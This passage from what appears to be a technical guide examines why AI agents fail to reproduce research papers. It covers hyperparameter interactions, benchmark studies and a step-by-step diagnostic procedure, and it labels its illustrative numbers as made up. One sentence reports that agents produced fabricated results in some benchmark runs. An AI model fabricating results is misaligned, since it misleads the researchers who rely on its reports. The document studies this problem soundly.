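| 1.1e-4 | 13.68% | 18.43% | +4.75 |
| 2e-4 | 15.92% | 20.00% | +4.08 |
| 3.6e-4 | 18.58% | 19.93% | +1.35 |
| 6.3e-4 | 19.60% | 17.99% | −1.61 |
| 1.1e-3 | 20.32% | 11.71% | −8.61 |
| 2e-3 | 16.95% | 1.52% | −15.43 |

The batch is eight times smaller in every row, but the effect ranges from a gain of almost 5 points to a loss of more than 15, because the best learning rate depends on the batch size. The best rate was about 2e-4 for a batch of 16 and 1.1e-3 for a batch of 128. A learning rate that was too low for the large batch suits the small batch better, while one that was already best for the large batch is too high for the small one.

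The effects of a wrong learning rate are just as uneven. With a batch size of 16, raising the learning rate by 78% from 2e-4 changed accuracy by only 0.07 percentage points. With a batch size of 128, the same percentage increase from 2e-3 reduced accuracy from 16.95% to 0.09%.

If the invented paper's learning rate of 3e-5 was tuned for a batch of 256, a batch of 32 would probably lower the accuracy. If the rate was copied from another paper, the smaller batch might even raise accuracy. These are guesses, since Lee and colleagues tested only LoRA and its variants. They also kept the number of warm-up steps and the schedule fixed, so their results don't show what a shorter warm-up does.

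### False failures, false successes and reversed rankings

Suppose a paper reports 20.32% for LoRA with a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 1.1e-3. An agent that uses a batch size of 16 gets 11.71% and reports that the paper doesn't reproduce. This conclusion is wrong, because the paper's number is correct.

If the agent also uses the wrong learning rate, 2e-4, its accuracy is 20.00%. That is only 0.32 points from the paper's figure, a gap about as large as chance alone could produce, so the agent reports a success despite two wrong settings. Either error alone would have lowered accuracy by at least 4 points, but together they almost cancel out. Anyone who later corrects only the batch size will get 15.92% and may conclude that the correction was a mistake.

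Many papers claim that one method is better than another, and a wrong setting can reverse that claim. Lee and colleagues compared LoRA with PiSSA, a variant that uses the main components of the model's original weights as the starting values of its small matrices. These are their results for a batch of 64:

| Learning rate | PiSSA | LoRA | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2e-4 for both | 20.68% | 17.54% | PiSSA by 3.14 points |
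| 1.1e-3 for both | 15.53% | 19.83% | LoRA by 4.30 points |
| The best one for each | 20.68% | 20.46% | PiSSA by 0.22 points |

If a paper used a learning rate of 2e-4 for both methods, it would report that PiSSA beats LoRA. An agent that mistakenly used 1.1e-3 for PiSSA alone would find LoRA ahead by 2.01 points. An error in the baseline's learning rate can also reverse the ranking. If the paper used 1.1e-3 for both methods and the agent used 2e-3 for LoRA alone, LoRA's accuracy would fall to 13.33%, and PiSSA would come out ahead.

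A learning rate error that affects both methods can also reverse their ranking, because they need different learning rates. Batch size has a similar effect. *Beware of the Batch Size* (2026) reports that changing the batch size alone can change accuracy by more than 10%. PiSSA did better with large batches and another variant, MiLoRA, did better with small ones, which matches the batch sizes used in the papers that introduced them. Plain LoRA with its best batch size beat both on maths.

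In *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), LoRA averaged 54.22 at a learning rate of 1e-6 and 90.75 at 5e-4, with little change between 1e-4 and 5e-4. Some variants beat LoRA at low learning rates, but their advantage shrank as LoRA approached its best score. An agent that set the learning rate too low for every method could therefore find an advantage that mostly disappears with better settings.

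Schaeffer (2026) describes a case involving text generation rather than training. A published paper claimed that min-p, a rule for choosing a language model's next token, gave better results than other rules. Schaeffer's team tested four rules on maths problems with nine models, 31 temperatures (a setting that controls randomness) and three seeds. The four rules performed about equally well when each had the same tuning budget.

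A ranking in the source paper may depend on the paper's settings. Lee and colleagues examined 64 papers on LoRA variants, and 46 of them gave results for a single fixed learning rate. A reproduction that uses a paper's exact settings should recover the published ranking, even if that ranking reflects poor tuning. A reproduction with better settings might not, so the report should explain whether the agent tried the paper's settings or better ones. An experiment's small scale can also reverse a paper's conclusion, as Yu and colleagues found in four runs.

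These experiments show how much one setting can change a score, but researchers chose all the values, so none of the results isolates the effect of settings that agents invented. To measure that effect, researchers would need the original configurations. They could then replace each invented value with the true one, rerun the experiment and record the change in score.

### How small risks add up

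An agent usually has to guess several settings. Call a guess acceptable if it doesn't change the paper's conclusion, and suppose that each guess has a 90% chance of being acceptable. If the guesses are independent, the chance that all of them are acceptable falls quickly:

- Five guesses: 0.9⁵ = 59%.
- Eight guesses: 0.9⁸ = 43%.
- Ten guesses: 0.9¹⁰ = 35%.

The guesses are unlikely to be independent, however. Hu and colleagues examined four cases from SA-Bench closely and found that agents drifted towards familiar templates, such as a standard image model or a minimal evaluation script, instead of following the paper's design. Settings from the same template tend to be right or wrong together.

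Suppose that 80% of papers follow common practice, and that an agent's guess has a 98% chance of being acceptable for these papers but only 58% for the rest. The average is still 90%. But the chance that all ten guesses are acceptable is now 0.8 × 0.98¹⁰ + 0.2 × 0.58¹⁰, or about 65%. This is much better than 35%, but the failures are harder to untangle. In a paper that departs from common practice, about four of the ten guesses will be wrong at once. (These percentages are made up.)

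The calculation also treats each guess as acceptable or not on its own, but the batch size and learning rate results show that this is often untrue. A learning rate of 2e-4 was nearly ideal for one batch size but lowered the result by more than 4 points with another.

Asking a second agent to check the first agent's guesses may not help much if it tends to make the same guesses. In tests by Kohler and colleagues, two agents got the same grade on a paper more often than chance would predict, especially if the same company had developed both. Some of that agreement must arise because some papers are harder to reproduce than others.

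### Attributing errors to the paper or the agent

Those tests are the most detailed attempt to find the causes of mismatches. Kohler and colleagues ran seven combinations of model and harness on their 48 social science papers, without showing the agents the original code or results. People had already reproduced the published numbers with the original code, so errors in those numbers were unlikely to cause a mismatch.

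The agents' coefficients had the same sign as the originals in 78% to 91% of cases, depending on the combination of model and harness. Always guessing "positive" would have been right 68% of the time. More than half of the coefficients fell within the original 95% confidence intervals for the worst combination, and over 80% did for the best, GPT-5.4 in the OpenCode harness.

These rates leave out coefficients that an agent never produced. The best combination produced 81% of the coefficients in the papers, so it got the sign right for about 74% of the total. It also used far more tokens and time than the others, which may explain part of its lead.

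For results that didn't match well, another agent compared the original code with the new code to find the difference and its source. The possible sources were a paper that omitted or contradicted what the original code did, missing data, a faulty summary of the methods, or an error by the agent that wrote the new code. The comparison found a specific source for more than three quarters of the differences. Papers were the most common source, followed by the agents that wrote the new code, though the strongest of these agents made relatively few errors.

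Two examples show how a missing detail becomes a wrong result:

- One paper didn't explain how its data coded political parties. Claude Code assumed that 100 meant Democrats. GPT-5.4 in OpenCode assumed 200, which was correct, and got a better grade.
- Another paper reported an F-statistic, a measure used in statistical tests, without naming the type. Claude Code used the one from a standard Python library. GPT-5.4 worked out the type that the authors had used and calculated it separately.

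In both cases the paper was equally vague for the two agents, but only one of them got a clear mismatch. When an agent guesses correctly, the omission isn't counted as an error. The number of errors blamed on papers therefore understates how often papers left something out, and a good match doesn't show that the description was complete.

The attributions are somewhat uncertain because a language model made them. In one example from the appendix, several agents replaced the same complex statistical procedure with a simpler one. The checker attributed Claude Code's change to a departure from its instructions, but attributed much the same change by GPT-5.3 Codex to omissions in the paper.

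Results also vary by chance. Kohler and colleagues ran two of the agents three times on 20 of the papers. For more than 80% of tables, the grades differed by at most one step, but about half of the individual coefficients differed significantly between two runs of the same agent. Comparing one run per setting would therefore be poor evidence of a setting's effect.

### When the number matches but the reasoning may not

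*Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge*, the astronomy study from September 2026, tested how far reasonable choices can change a single result. AI agents tried several times to reproduce a published paper on old stars near the centre of the Milky Way. They always confirmed its main finding that these stars cluster towards the centre, but they couldn't match its numbers. The paper's stated selection rule gave nearly 30,000 stars, whereas the original analysis used about 18,000 to 20,000. The agents also failed to match the reported spread of the stars, about 2.7 kiloparsecs (roughly 8,800 light years).

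The researchers found three choices that the paper didn't settle:

- which stars to include (three options)
- whether to leave out the region near the plane of the galaxy (two options)
- whether to correct a small systematic error in the measurements behind the stars' distances (two options)

This gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 possible analyses. The researchers fixed the list in advance, ran all twelve, and only then compared them with the published value. The results ranged from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs, and one was about 2.70.

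The match is weak evidence that the original authors carried out this analysis. If twelve results were spread evenly over this range, any value in it would be within about 0.06 of one of them. The researchers had also seen the published value in their first attempt, although they report that it played no part in the design. They conclude that a matching number doesn't show that an agent has reconstructed the original reasoning.

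The matching analysis included the correction to the distance measurements. The paper gave the size of that correction, and the agents had read it, but they didn't realise that it belonged in this calculation until they saw its effect in the twelve results. An inventory could list such a value as stated in the paper, and a program could confirm the quotation, but the agent might still leave the value out of the step that needs it.

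Two models separately audited each of the study's 13 *Nature* papers, and a human expert reviewed the problems they found. Eleven of the papers left at least one choice open. One, for example, gives the number of simulated samples as 330 in the text, but as 1,000 and 200 in two parts of a figure. The researchers warn that some of the problems may come from faulty text extraction, so the true number of ambiguous papers could be lower. They didn't measure how much each ambiguity would change the results, except in the Milky Way paper.

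### Whether fuller specifications help

If missing details cause failures, supplying them should raise the success rate. Liu and colleagues tested this with their Agent-Native Research Artifact, a folder of text files and code that an agent reads instead of the paper. One part describes the claims and methods, and another contains the code and a list of the hyperparameters, with reasons and sensible ranges. The others record failed attempts and raw results. The artifact also has a place for seeds, hardware and library versions.

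The researchers chose 15 of the PaperBench papers whose expert requirements they had already compared with the text, and set ten tasks for each. One agent received the artifact, while the other received the paper and the authors' code. Both agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the same token budget. A judge marked the results without knowing which agent had done the work.

| Difficulty of the tasks | Paper and code | Artifact | Gain in points |
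|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80.2% | 85.1% | 4.9 |
| Medium | 62.9% | 68.5% | 5.6 |
| Hard | 46.0% | 54.5% | 8.5 |
| All, with harder tasks counting for more | 57.4% | 64.4% | 7.0 |

The gain was largest on hard tasks, such as training a model or comparing methods. These tasks depend most on settings, so the pattern fits the idea that missing details were part of the problem. In a separate test, an agent answered 92.6% of configuration questions correctly with the artifact, up from 67.8% without it.

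But the two agents' materials also differed in other ways. The researchers used PaperBench's expert requirements to help build the artifacts, and used such requirements again to mark the tasks. The artifact could therefore direct an agent to the details that would earn marks, an advantage that someone reproducing a new paper wouldn't have. It was also better organised than a PDF and a code repository. Hu and colleagues had the impression that the easiest papers in SA-Bench put most of their details in one algorithm box and one table, so better organisation may help even without new information.

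Some of the gain had little to do with settings. On one of the papers with the largest improvements, the agent with the artifact rewrote the code in PyTorch and trained 17 models. The agent without it struggled to get the original software working and made only three training attempts. Liu and colleagues also found made-up results in one run with the artifact and in two without it.

The size of the gain is also uncertain. Each paper was run only once per condition, although a statistical test across the papers suggests that the gain is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.028). The scores listed for the 15 papers average 61.6% with the artifact and 56.0% without, a gain of 5.6 points rather than 7.0. For one paper, the result is given as a gain of 6.1 points in the text but a loss of 5.8 in the table. A more direct test would give both agents the same paper and code, and give only one of them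 a plain list of the missing settings.

### What RECLAIM shows about settings

The success rate was much lower in RECLAIM, a benchmark of 100 NeurIPS papers by Salunkhe and colleagues, but it isn't comparable with Liu and colleagues' rates. RECLAIM runs were scored on whether they recovered one number within a set tolerance, whereas Liu and colleagues gave credit for each requirement. Of the 400 RECLAIM runs, 73 reproduced the target result. The strongest agent's rate fell from 41% with the authors' code, data and weights to 12% without code, where another agent did slightly better, at 15%.

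A language model assigned most runs a main outcome. These were the most common failures:

| Failure | Runs |
|---|---|
| Ran a faithful experiment but missed the target range | 76 |
| Rebuilt the method without checking it against the paper's numbers | 63 |
| Ran the wrong experiment | 46 |
| Measured the wrong released model or file | 38 |

No label refers to a wrong setting, although one could have caused any of these failures. The closest evidence is the 7 papers whose released files contradict a setting in the text. Salunkhe and colleagues mention these conflicts alongside the runs that measured the wrong model or file, but don't report how many failures the conflicts caused.

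The 76 near misses are the hardest to explain. Nobody reproduced the papers by hand on the same computers, so the researchers can't tell whether the agents' mistakes or differences in seeds and hardware caused the misses. In 24 of these runs, the agent could use the paper's released trained weights to measure the result without training a model. A different training seed can't explain those misses, but hardware, randomness in the evaluation or a wrong evaluation setting could.

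At least 58 of the 73 successful runs ran the experiment with the authors' script, compared with 160 of the 299 failed runs. The script often includes the authors' settings, though papers with a working script are probably easier to reproduce anyway. When successful agents had to rebuild a method, they checked the new part against a number in the paper before starting a long run. Small trial runs were less useful, as they took place in 62% of the successful runs and 49% of the failed ones.

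### Finding the setting behind a mismatch

The agent should start with the checks that take almost no time or compute. It can compare the resolved configuration with the provenance records, and compare the number of examples, training steps and model parameters with any numbers the paper reports. In the Milky Way study, the error appeared in the number of stars long before it appeared in the final result. In the running example, the agent could spot the wrong batch size immediately from the count of 9,375 steps.

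If the cause is still unclear, the agent needs to run experiments. Before it starts, it should write down the settings it will vary, the alternatives it will try for each, and the number of runs. It should use these runs only for diagnosis, because an agent that searches until its score matches the paper's will often find a match even if its program is faulty.

The first experiment measures how much the score varies by chance. Suppose the invented paper reports 84.2% from a single run, and the agent repeats its own unchanged configuration with five seeds. It gets 82.6%, 82.9%, 83.1%, 83.1% and 83.3%. The mean is 83.0% and the standard deviation is 0.26 points. If the paper's run varied by the same amount, the difference between it and the agent's mean would have a standard deviation of

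0.26 × √(1 + 1/5) ≈ 0.29 points.

The actual difference is 1.2 points, about four times the 0.3 points that seed variation could explain, so seeds alone are unlikely to account for it.

Next, the agent changes one doubtful setting at a time and returns each one to its previous value before changing another. It should begin with the settings that are most likely to matter. These include assumed values, but also stated values that it could have misread. When it changes a setting, it must recalculate the values derived from it. These made-up results each use three seeds:

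| Change | Mean accuracy | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay of 0 instead of 0.01 | 83.1% | +0.1 |
| Sequence length of 256 instead of 512 | 82.7% | −0.3 |
| Cosine schedule instead of linear | 83.2% | +0.2 |
| Total batch of 256 instead of 32, with steps and warm-up recalculated | 84.1% | +1.1 |

With this many runs, a difference of less than about 0.4 points could easily be chance, and only changing the batch size made a larger difference. The agent should then reread the passage on batch size and correct the setting because the paper states 256, not because the score improved. If a different weight decay had closed the gap instead, that value would still be an assumption, since the paper gives none.

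Changing one setting at a time can fail when two are wrong. The measurements by Lee and colleagues include a clear example. Suppose the paper used a batch of 128 and a learning rate of 1.1e-3, while the agent used 16 and 1.1e-4:

| Configuration | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Agent's configuration | 18.43% |
| Only the batch size corrected | 13.68% |
| Only the learning rate corrected | 11.71% |
| Both corrected | 20.32% |

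Each correction alone makes the result worse, so an agent that tested them only one at a time would reject both. If the effects were additive, correcting both would give 13.68 + 11.71 − 18.43 = 6.96%. The actual result is 20.32% because the best learning rate depends on the batch size.

The last step is therefore to change settings in pairs, even if changing either one alone didn't help. Testing every pair soon takes a lot of compute. With eight doubtful settings and one alternative for each, there are 8 single changes, 28 pairs and 256 combinations in all, and each needs several seeds. It makes sense to start with pairs known to interact, such as batch size and learning rate, or learning rate and weight decay, which AdamW multiplies together. If the mismatch is in how a method ranks against a baseline, the agent should test the settings of both.

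If a change seems to explain the mismatch, the agent should repeat it with new seeds, because the best of many results is partly luck. If nothing explains it, the cause may be a bug, a different version of the data or an error in the paper. The agent should report the mismatch as unexplained and list the changes it tried. If the authors can supply their training log, it may help explain the mismatch faster than more runs would, because it could show the first step at which the two experiments differ.
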